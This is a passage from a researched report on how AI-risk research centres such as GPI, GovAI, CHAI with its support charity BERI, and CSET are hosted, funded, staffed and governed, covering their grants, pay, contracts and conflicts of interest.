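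One reply is that later centuries may be better than this one. If their value grows steadily (*v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on), the project is worth more, at *fv*/*r*, but its value still falls as risk rises. A 10 per cent cut in risk is then worth half of the present century's value when the risk is 20 per cent, and ten times that century's value when the risk is 1 per cent.

A stronger reply is that the danger may be temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, and 0.01 per cent in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent would then be worth about 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead of two, the same cut is worth only about three. The argument that reducing risk now has enormous value therefore depends on the risk soon falling to a very low level.

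Thorstad thinks there is too little reason to expect this. He considers the arguments that humanity might become safe by growing wiser or by settling other planets, and finds neither strong enough. Someone who believes that advanced AI will soon either destroy humanity or protect it permanently will disagree. The arithmetic shows that the usual case for reducing extinction risk depends on which view is right, but it cannot settle that question.

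Thorstad posted an early version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022. Open Philanthropy made an award to GPI that month and two more in 2023. GPI's forum account publicised the journal version in July 2023 (EA Forum, *Global Priorities Institute*) and its summary of his singularity paper in May 2024. Thorstad, Greaves and their colleague Jacob Barrett later edited a book on longtermism.

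This is good evidence that GPI's staff could publicly criticise a central belief of their largest funder, with the institute's help, without the funder withdrawing. It does not show how free other researchers felt. Thorstad's criticism was also of a kind that GPI was set up to value, since he accepted the method of multiplying probabilities by values and disputed the inputs. The video questionnaire may have discouraged or excluded people who rejected the whole approach, and a list of publications does not include research that nobody was hired to do.

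### The closure

In a note to his history of FHI in November 2024, Ough cited GPI as an example of a comparable group that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. He called it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". GPI published its three new agendas that same month.

On 1 December Vivalt wrote in the discussion of the agendas that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, would be acting director. Another reader, lilly, noticed that Open Philanthropy's website showed no new grant for a year and asked whether GPI's budget was shrinking. Vivalt agreed that funding was "not as free as it was previously", but said this picture was misleading because grants can cover work many years ahead and their listed dates do not match when GPI received the money. She did not mention any plan to close GPI.

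GPI closed at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page describes its work and offers a sign-up for news of any future research that continues its mission, but gives no reason for the closure. The university, Open Philanthropy and GPI's directors do not appear to have explained it publicly, and it is not clear who made the decision. Vivalt's comments about funding, made eight months earlier, were about a different question and do not explain the closure. Publishing in leading journals had made GPI easier for other philosophers to recognise, but the institute lasted seven and a half years, less than half as long as FHI.

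## The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

FHI's AI governance team began at Yale, where the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded a research group on the global politics of AI in 2016. A second programme followed at Oxford in 2017. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) succeeded both in 2018, as part of FHI.

Much of its work at Oxford was political science. Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi studied the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, for lessons about governing other powerful technologies. They found that such radical schemes can win broad support when the danger is great enough, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The team also surveyed 524 machine learning researchers about the ethics and governance of AI. According to GovAI's annual report for 2021, the team's paper on cooperation and AI led to a new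 $15 million foundation for the subject.

### Why it left

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to GovAI's announcement that year, Oxford said he could not hold the dual appointment on which the centre's status at the university depended. GovAI did not explain why it could not stay under another director. Finding one may have been difficult, since Sandberg says FHI could hardly ever appoint senior people from outside philosophy.

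GovAI added that it had already considered setting up a non-profit, which would have much lower administrative overheads and could take on new kinds of work. By then, most of its members were at other universities, companies and think tanks.

GovAI did not mention the faculty's recent freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising, but it had a reason to be tactful. Five FHI staff, including Toby Ord and Ben Garfinkel, still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation. In its report for the year, GovAI described greater flexibility in hiring and fundraising as a significant result of leaving. The team probably left when it did because of the DeepMind job, while the freeze gave it less reason to stay. Oxford does not appear to have published its own account.

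### Independence in two steps

The centre first moved from Oxford to another host, Effective Ventures. This charity was its fiscal sponsor, so it held the centre's money and had legal authority over it. GovAI had an advisory board, but the charity's trustees had the final say. The trustees later decided to spin off all the charity's projects.

GovAI separated from Effective Ventures in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It is now an American tax-exempt charity that controls a British non-profit company. On its website, GovAI dates its independence to 2021, but the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 GovAI's "first full year as an independent organization".

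The break with FHI was also gradual. When the centre relaunched as a non-profit, it shared a building with FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, according to GovAI. Garfinkel was its acting director while still a research fellow at FHI, where he led the AI governance team. Dafoe became president and joined the advisory board, and Garfinkel later became the permanent director. In April 2025 the centre moved its British office from Oxford to London to be closer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits. It now also has an office in Washington.

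The centre has grown quickly. It named ten people in its core team when it relaunched. It had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, counting visiting researchers. That is about as many as FHI had at its largest. Spending almost doubled, from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025.

After leaving Oxford, the centre still relied on its main donor, Open Philanthropy. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund over $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $170,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry. In its 2024 report, GovAI said it relied on a relatively small number of donors and planned to hire a fundraiser to find more. Its main funders in 2025 were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund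 and Longview Philanthropy.

### Working conditions before and after

Job advertisements are the best evidence on pay and contracts. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s *Senior Research Scholar* advertisement, apparently from 2019, was for a post in the Faculty of Philosophy that covered AI strategy. GovAI's *Research Fellow* and *Research Scholar* pages, both from 2026, give the terms outside the university. The Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* page gives Oxford's pay for similar work in November 2026. Most of the evidence on other conditions comes from people who left or who worked at FHI.

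| Condition | Inside Oxford | Outside Oxford | Source | One side's word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring speed | Freeze from late 2020 | More flexibility; staff doubled in two years | Sandberg and Ough; GovAI's 2021 report; GovAI's 2025 report | Yes |
| Pay | £32,236–£36,609 in about 2019; £50,067–£59,396 for a senior post in 2026 | £84,000–£103,500 for a fellow in London | Future of Humanity Institute; Oxford Martin School; GovAI | No |
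| Contract length | Two years, longer if funds allowed | Two years, renewable; one year for visiting scholars | Future of Humanity Institute; GovAI; GovAI | No |
| Policy work | Mostly foundational research, with more advice from about 2019 | Secondments and advice to governments and companies | GovAI's 2021 comments; GovAI's 2025 report | Yes |
| Outside money | Fundraising freeze | $3.8 million raised in 2021 | Sandberg; GovAI's 2021 report | Yes |
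| Academic standing | Oxford research centre | Think tank | GovAI's announcement; GovAI's website | Yes, but undisputed |

Pay changed the most when GovAI left Oxford. A GovAI fellow in London earns about 70 per cent more than a senior postdoctoral researcher in AI governance at Oxford, although the jobs are not identical.

GovAI's contracts have not become longer since it left Oxford. It still offers two-year contracts, even though the dismissal rules that Sandberg blamed for FHI's short contracts no longer apply to it. Time-limited donations are therefore probably a more important cause of short contracts than he suggests.

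Neither organisation has published how long it takes to fill a post. FHI planned in its advertisement to draw up a longlist on 22 February and hold interviews in March, which is not slow. GovAI's applicants complete a written application, a reasoning test, one or two paid work tests and two interviews. If GovAI hires faster, it is probably because it doesn't need a faculty's permission. It can also consider more people, since it has no strict educational requirement, while FHI required a master's degree for the post it advertised.

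The saving on overheads is harder to confirm. An independent centre has to pay for things that a university would provide, and GovAI has hired its own recruiters and a general counsel. In 2025 it spent $2.4 million, about 20 per cent of its total spending, on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office.

GovAI's policy work had started to grow before the centre left Oxford. In comments on its 2021 announcement, it explained that the field was maturing and governments increasingly wanted rules on AI. It would probably have done more policy work wherever it was based. Since then it has lent staff to the British government and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares their policies. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets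 out how companies can meet their legal obligations.

Luca Righetti's December 2025 report on bioterrorism is an example of the research the centre now offers such readers. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score does not show how many people might die. Righetti considered a case in which AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, equivalent to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. This implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters arrived at similar central estimates, but all were very uncertain.

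The centre also trains people through three-month fellowships, which received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 670 two years earlier. It took 81 fellows by one count in its annual report and 74 by another. About 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term AI governance job a year after finishing.

### Company money and company ties

Dafoe's new job drew criticism as soon as the centre announced it. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, ofer, pointed out that regulation could affect Alphabet's share price, while GovAI's research agenda included the question of when and how governments should take control of AI companies. Dafoe would help lead an organisation that studied this question while working for DeepMind. Ofer first claimed that Alphabet was obliged to maximise its share price, then withdrew the claim but kept the objection. The objection does not depend on that claim, because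 a conflict of interest requires only that Dafoe's employer could gain or lose from the centre's work.

GovAI replied that it would keep working on regulation and that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from related decisions, for example if the centre ranked AI companies by how responsible they were. It also described its policy work so far as cautious and said it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. GovAI meant this to reassure, but a critic could find it worrying, because researchers who avoid that judgment pose little threat to a company.

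GovAI's *conflict of interest* policy requires staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict to stay out of the relevant decision, and those with a strong conflict must not offer opinions on it either. The policy discloses Dafoe's post at DeepMind and names the main funders, with Open Philanthropy providing most of the money. GovAI "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations", and it refuses any donation it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy.

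These rules work better for a single decision, such as whether to publish a paper, than against gradual influence on which questions researchers choose. The word "currently" also leaves room for company donations later. Ofer had asked for a permanent ban, arguing that the mere prospect of future money could affect a centre's behaviour.

The public cannot check every donor to GovAI because some are anonymous. GovAI removed one funder's name from its 2021 report because the donor wanted to remain anonymous, but it confirmed that the donor was a non-profit whose money came from outside the AI industry. Several donors also gave anonymously in 2024.

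Dafoe left the board in 2024, which ended the most direct conflict. In 2021 the centre had also said it was aiming for a board on which none of industry, policy or academia held a majority. Four of the five directors in its 2025 report work at universities: Ord at Oxford, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, Jeffrey Ding at George Washington University and Helen Toner at Georgetown. This academic majority misses the target, but it should worry ofer less than a majority from industry or policy would.

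GovAI still has other ties to companies. It comments on AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model would be too dangerous and how the company would respond. It also prepares analysis for private companies on request, and former fellows work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who hopes to work for one of these companies might hesitate to criticise it. There is some evidence against this worry. In 2025, GovAI researchers published concerns about policies that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model.

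### Oxford's new AI governance group

Oxford has continued to work on AI governance in a different part of the university, the Martin School, through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Robert Trager, an international relations scholar, leads the initiative with Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher.

The School hosts the Initiative, whereas it had only helped fund FHI. It was set up to run time-limited, interdisciplinary programmes, so a group of lawyers, computer scientists and political scientists on short contracts is normal there. This avoids the mismatch that caused problems for FHI, but because the School expects its programmes to end, the Initiative has little assurance of permanence.

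Jobs at the Oxford AI Governance Initiative are no more secure than those in the Faculty of Philosophy. The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk (Oxford AI Governance Initiative)* (2026) advertisement offered two years at £49,119 to £58,265, or less for someone with less experience. The university's *Early Career Research Fellow in Philosophy/Ethics in AI (AI and Theoretical Philosophy)* job description offered three years in the faculty from October 2025, at £38,674 to £46,913 plus a £2,000 research allowance. The Initiative's researcher, however, was expected to work with policymakers and international organisations.

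Open Philanthropy's £4,251,555 grant of March 2025 provides a little over £1 million a year for four years. It pays for a programme in technical AI governance, the study of how technical tools can help governments and companies control AI. About three months earlier, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had complained in *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* that governments, industry and philanthropists were investing too little in this subject, and had announced that it would expand its own programme. Its researchers therefore already wanted to do this work before the award, though they may have been discussing it with the funder by then.

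One of the Initiative's projects is about how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. If two governments agreed to limit the computing used to train AI models, each would want to inspect the other's data centres without revealing its own secrets. In November 2026 the Initiative was hiring two researchers to look for verification methods that protect privacy and resist attack. It had already published papers on verifying how chips are made and on recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre when neither side trusts the other's processors.

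The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications* page lists at least ten items between mid-February and early November 2026. Besides the technical papers, they include work on investors, the G20 and inequality between people with better and worse AI agents. It is not clear which of these the grant paid for. The Initiative also held a meeting in New Delhi before India's AI summit. Trager and his team advised the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, on its AI governance talks, and the ITU thanked them for this in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

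GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative share several people. Trager also leads GovAI's work on international governance, according to the Initiative's *Robert Trager* page. Ord is a senior researcher at the Initiative, which also lists Garfinkel, who runs GovAI, as a postdoctoral researcher. If GovAI's account of 2021 is right, Oxford objected to Dafoe combining his post with a job at DeepMind, but it accepts researchers who also work for a non-profit.

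The university can also offer doctorates, which GovAI cannot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed seven new doctoral students in technical AI governance in its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*. A student who started in October 2026 and took three and a half years would finish in spring 2030, about a year after the end of a four-year grant that began in March 2025.

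## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the charity that supports it

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, with Stuart Russell as director. Russell already had a permanent job at the university. He holds a named chair in engineering and co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. He also leads the Berkeley branch of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

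Open Philanthropy paid for the launch. It wrote in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks of advanced AI. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research.

Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency), and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, presumably his share of the Cambridge centre's grant. Most of this was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He estimated that CHAI could spend up to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's first award averaged $1.1 million a year. The funder gave even odds that within two years CHAI would be spending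 at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

Open Philanthropy later gave more, partly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate charity that hires, buys and pays on behalf of university groups:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
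| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors for CHAI, and BERI's own staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Researchers and other support |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Research and student training, over five years |
| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster |
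| After February 2022 | BERI | $500,000 | Interns |

The university received about $17.7 million of this and BERI about $3 million. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records the largest award, the amount of which the funder updated in April 2024. That award came to about $2.4 million a year, so Open Philanthropy's funding alone never brought CHAI near the $7 million Russell had in mind.

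### Professors and their students

By April 2022 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of five, according to *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022). Another 18 professors and researchers were affiliates. The centre is part of Berkeley's AI research laboratory and has branches at Cornell and Michigan.

CHAI's main idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want. Designers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, which may be wrong. CHAI instead proposes a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it assigns a 60 per cent chance to an action being worth +10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If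 the machine first lets the user switch it off, and the user knows which value is correct, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A machine that was certain of the +10 would gain nothing by waiting. The argument weakens if users misjudge their own interests, and CHAI's researchers have also studied people who are unsure of their preferences.

CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective general AI conferences because it did not want the work confined to what Russell called a "small and cloistered" safety community. The Global Priorities Institute had a similar strategy in philosophy, but CHAI's students needed such papers for their careers anyway. CHAI researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) counted 32 papers by students in the following reporting year. In one project from that period, researchers found a simple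 way to beat Go programs that normally defeat the best human players.

Ten students finished their doctorates over the two periods. Some became professors or postdocs at institutions including MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and others joined DeepMind, the self-driving car company Cruise or FAR.ai, a new safety research organisation. People on short contracts at Oxford also went on to work in the field, but their contracts did not lead to a degree.

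### What tenure changes

Because FHI's staff were on short contracts, it began to lose them soon after its host stopped hiring. In a similar freeze at Berkeley, CHAI would lose its postdocs and engineers, but the professors would remain and the university could keep admitting students. Prospective students apply to Berkeley and name the professor they want to work with, according to CHAI's *Our People*. CHAI therefore does not have to create a post each time it wants a new researcher.

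The students still depend partly on donors. Doctoral students in technical subjects in the US usually live on a supervisor's research money, teaching wages, or an outside fellowship, and Open Philanthropy's awards contributed to the research money. If the awards stopped, CHAI would probably take fewer students. Current students could look for teaching work or join another professor's project, whereas an FHI researcher whose contract ended had to leave.

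The department also decides whether a thesis is good enough, so most of CHAI's students have to do work that counts as computer science. This limits what they can study, but only mildly, since CHAI wants to change how computer scientists build AI. Unlike FHI's subject, CHAI's suited its department, which may have protected the centre as much as Russell's tenure did.

However, a director has less control over professors than over staff hired for a project. CHAI's investigators run their own laboratories, and its publication list includes general work on robot planning that they might well have done without a safety centre. The count of 54 papers therefore overstates what the donors' money added. Russell's tenure also doesn't guarantee the centre's future, and much of Open Philanthropy's original case for funding CHAI was about him.

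CHAI was still operating in 2026. Its website lists professors at Berkeley and elsewhere, though one entry still includes a call for students to apply in autumn 2024. Recent papers featured by CHAI are largely by doctoral students, interns and visitors, and include one on making language models less likely to flatter their users. The 2021 award covered five years, ending around January 2026. It is not clear what has replaced the award, or whether CHAI still had some of it to spend.

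### A charity for the jobs a university does slowly

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who was a full-time researcher at CHAI from 2017 to 2021, founded BERI in early 2017. Its first grant was $14,838 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is linked to effective altruism. This was all the money the fund had at the time; Critch had asked for $50,000. According to the fund's *March 2017* (2017), its manager knew Critch and thought that a body independent of any university could help several groups and act faster than a university could.

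BERI soon asked Open Philanthropy for $403,890. In the proposal, BERI (2017) argued that some useful tasks do little for a young academic's career, which depends on publishing. An engineer who hopes to work in industry, however, may be glad to spend a year making research software usable. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017), Open Philanthropy agreed that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on support services.

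CHAI's website is a small, well-documented example of how this works. The comparison below relies on the Oxford and Cambridge procedures described earlier for the university side, and Berkeley's may differ in detail.

1. CHAI needs a web developer. Smitha Milli, who was about to start her doctorate, had built the site and was looking after it herself. CHAI began hiring a contractor through Berkeley and used BERI's developer in the meantime.

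2. BERI decides whether to help. Its executive director considers how much the task matters and whether someone else could do it, and consults advisers. In a university, the department has to support the request and may need a central office to approve the cost.

3. BERI chooses someone. Its usual policy is to try people on small projects for about two months before offering them more, and it budgeted for several trials per role. A university normally advertises a job and interviews candidates, and then has to honour the contract if the choice turns out badly.

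4. BERI signs the contract and pays the developer. The university would first need an account with the money in it, and would take on the legal duties of an employer or customer.

5. The developer does the work. Anyone at CHAI could email him a change, and he usually made it the same day. Milli said this needed almost no oversight and left her more time for AI research.

BERI's account shows that the charity had someone at work before the university did, but BERI did not record how long CHAI had been waiting for Berkeley's contractor, and it was describing its own success to a possible funder. Gianna Kone, Russell's administrator at Berkeley, also supported the proposal. She wrote that BERI's event coordinator had done the work for CHAI's 2017 workshop because it fell outside working hours and university staff could not help at short notice. She wanted the arrangement to continue.

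Larger purchases work similarly. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to buy computing equipment for CHAI and hire a part-time administrator to run it, according to Good Ventures. If the money had gone to Berkeley under Coefficient Giving's present cap on overheads, the university could have kept about $102,000 of it. The saving would have been smaller than that because BERI also has running costs. If the equipment was on campus, Berkeley may also have paid for its space, electricity and cooling. Neither Open Philanthropy nor BERI has said who owns the equipment.

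### From one centre to more than a hundred

Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020. His post *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022) gives examples of its work: hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying contractors abroad, and buying from a supplier the university does not use. The charity has also supported FHI and Cambridge's CSER, which BERI's *Mission* (2021) named alongside CHAI. Effective Ventures did similar work for groups in Oxford.

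BERI advertised for an engineer to build a software library for a University of Massachusetts laboratory that studies machine learning with built-in safety constraints. The Long-Term Future Fund had provided funding for at least a year. A potential applicant asked how much the project would help AI safety. BERI replied that it knew of no public discussion of the question, but suggested that the fund's decision to support the project might count as evidence that it would help.

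BERI worked with 14 university groups at the start of 2022, 22 that July and 37 by January 2024. In 2026, BERI said it had worked with more than 150 groups and projects since 2017 and spent over $33 million on its programmes. Elsewhere on the same page it gives the number of groups as over 115 or over 105, perhaps because it has not updated every figure.

BERI had $7.27 million in revenue, $6.95 million in expenses and 30 employees in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI says only two people worked full-time on running the charity. The rest presumably worked for particular groups or programmes, including MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. BERI now also acts as a fiscal sponsor for projects, as Effective Ventures did for GovAI, so it no longer serves only universities.

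By July 2022 BERI had received over $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. These are familiar donors, so a university group that uses BERI to avoid its own administration may become more dependent on the people who already fund it.

### Speed and accountability

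The best evidence of what BERI achieves is its own survey of people it had helped. In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 of them, and 28 replied. On average, they thought 35 per cent of their projects would not have happened without the charity and 54 per cent would have been slower or taken more work. Only one person said BERI had ever slowed a project down. Satisfied users were probably more likely to reply, and few people would complain much about a free service. But even if the true figures are half as high, BERI made a difference to over 40 per cent of the projects.

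The complaints were mild. One person thought BERI's advice was sometimes wrong. Another lost BERI's help after leaving a research group and had to move operations to another organisation. Similarly, a group that has handed its payments and contracts to an outside charity has to make new arrangements for them if the charity withdraws.

Some staff work with university researchers but report to BERI. In July 2022, Bernath wrote in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (sawyer, 2022) that everyone the charity had hired in the previous three years was embedded in a particular research group. BERI's *Research Assistant for AI Standards Development* (2022) offered $30 to $50 an hour for an assistant who would report to a BERI analyst and help with work planned by the analyst and his UC Berkeley colleagues.

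This could cause trouble if, say, a student had a complaint about a BERI engineer. The university could probably bar the engineer from its buildings, but it could not discipline someone it did not employ. BERI's *Transparency* describes the charity's own procedure, under which complaints go to its executive director or, anonymously, to an outside mediator. BERI also has a code of conduct for employees and contractors. There appears to be no public record of a case that neither the university's nor BERI's procedures covered, or of a university objecting to the arrangement.

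The missing money is easier to document. What BERI spends on a group is not university spending, so the university's accounts give an incomplete picture of what the group costs. The gap varies a good deal:

| Group | Through the university | Through BERI | BERI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $17.7 million | $3.0 million | 14% |
| InterACT Lab, Berkeley | $775,000 | $59,400 | 7% |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, Chicago | $245,000 | About $136,000 | 36% |

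The table covers only Open Philanthropy's awards. The InterACT figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, and the Chicago figures come from Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*. Anyone can find both halves of each award, but a faculty that judged CHAI only by its own accounts would underestimate how much support the centre needs.

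The original donors are harder to identify. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as BERI's largest source of funds from 2020 to 2024, at $12.9 million. That foundation manages accounts from which other people recommend grants, so its name does not show whose money it was. BERI publishes its tax filings and audits, and in its own list of donors it tries to name the person behind such an account, but only with that person's permission. If BERI pays a contractor directly, no money reaches the university, so a donor-review committee like Oxford's may have nothing to check.

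Critch's overlapping roles create a possible conflict of interest. On his website, he lists himself as BERI's president, a part-time researcher at CHAI and an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given BERI money. The conflict was probably greatest in 2017, when BERI's executive director, who vetted requests for help, was also a full-time AI safety researcher. The director was almost certainly Critch, so he would have been judging requests from the centre where he worked. BERI has a conflict of interest policy, and there is no evidence that he favoured CHAI improperly, since the funders had paid BERI to help CHAI. Outsiders cannot easily check how other groups fared, because BERI planned to tell funders why it refused requests but not to publish its reasons.

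## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The grant was larger than everything FHI is known to have received in nineteen years. Cambridge's CSER had waited almost three years for its first researchers, but CSET opened with a director, a founding team and enough money to hire dozens more. Georgetown announced the new centre in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

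The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy confidentially asked people in defence and intelligence about him and concluded that they respected him. According to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy also believed he shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. His colleagues included a former chief judge of the military appeals court; William Hannas, who had analysed Chinese science and technology for the CIA; and Dewey Murdick, a data scientist who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy.

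Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials often mistook technological superiority for security. A country that races ahead can still suffer accidents or frighten a rival into striking first, and Open Philanthropy wanted officials to hear about those dangers. It also worried that CSET might draw so much attention to AI that regulation came too early. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET.

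### Who pays for it

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2,000,000 | AI and cybersecurity, over two years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8,000,000 | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |
| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | Support for one year |

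Open Philanthropy's three awards add up to $101.9 million. The Hewlett Foundation, the other large foundation in the table, describes its first grant as support for a new team on AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics (*Georgetown University*). In its annual report for 2023, CSET (2023) lists twelve donors besides Open Philanthropy and gives a range for how much each had given. Together they had given between $4.8 million and $22.4 million, so Open Philanthropy had supplied between 82 and 95 per cent of the total.

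Most of this money was general support. Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, said in CSET's announcement of the 2021 funding that it let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. The support also let the centre grow quickly, from two people at the start to more than 50 full-time staff in 2021 and 63 in 2023. Toner took over from Murdick on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, which gives the team's size as 50. She was still interim director in April 2026, but her staff page now omits the word "interim".

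CSET has not published a budget for 2026. Open Philanthropy's awards average about $15 million a year if they covered 2019 to 2025, as the centre said they would. The latest annual report (CSET, 2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among the 2025 donors. This may only mean that it made no new gift that year, and neither side appears to have announced that the funding was renewed or ended. The listed gifts total at least $2.4 million but could be worth much more, because they are reported in bands and the top band has no upper limit. The two donors in that band are Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

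Companies have become a more visible source of funding. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI among its donors since it opened, along with a safety fund run by an AI industry body. Unlike GovAI, CSET accepts donations from firms whose products it studies, although Nvidia's gift in 2025 was less than $15,000.

### Analysts, translators and former officials

CSET draws up its research agenda partly from questions that policymakers send in, whereas a philosopher at FHI could spend years on a question that no official had asked. Data scientists and software engineers work alongside the analysts, and a translation team had put 510 foreign documents, most of them Chinese, into English by the end of 2023. That year, staff published more than 50 reports, gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times, mostly to congressional committees.

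Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service is a suitable host for CSET because it teaches international affairs and so has little reason to question why the centre's researchers write for officials. Several of CSET's founders had already worked in government or taught security policy. The centre employed 37 Georgetown students as interns in 2023.

CSET also set out to train people for policy jobs, so an analyst leaving for a government department meets one of the centre's goals. By 2021 its former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and some current staff were serving in government as fellows.

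Former government officials have also joined the centre's new advisory board. Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls at the Commerce Department, joined in October 2025. So did Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official whom CSET lists as head of federal civilian business at the AI company Anthropic.

### One report and an executive order

In February 2023, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of CSET published a report on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Policymakers in Washington were then debating whether to restrict such investment, but they had little data. Weinstein and Luong identified more than 160 American investors in these companies and called for more detailed data on the money going to China's AI industry. CSET says the report reached important people in Congress and the administration. President Biden then signed an executive order on outbound investment, which CSET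 says "ultimately reflected some of the same policies" as the report.

The last step is the weakest, because CSET does not say which policies matched and quotes no official who used the report. The administration was already considering restrictions, so Weinstein and Luong may have influenced the order or recommended what officials already planned to do. CSET also has an interest in appearing influential, since it makes the claim in an annual report in which it thanks donors and seeks more.

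Citations are better evidence of influence, though the influence they show is usually smaller. The White House's 2023 plan for AI research cited work by Ali Crawford, a CSET analyst, on how prize competitions encourage innovation. A national advisory committee on AI highlighted the centre's recommendations on immigration. In both cases, someone writing policy had evidently read the research. The National Security Commission on AI also cited CSET, but that citation is less independent because Matheny was one of its commissioners.

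A more recent CSET project used the same method with better data. Analysts examined nearly 3,000 contract awards for AI-related defence work in China to see which firms supply its military, and found commercial companies selling alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. The Wall Street Journal reported the findings first, and the chairman of the House committee on China, John Moolenaar, spoke at a conference based partly on them. Moolenaar's speech shows his interest, but CSET is again the only source for the claim that the report also informed congressional oversight of chip exports.

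### From Georgetown to the White House

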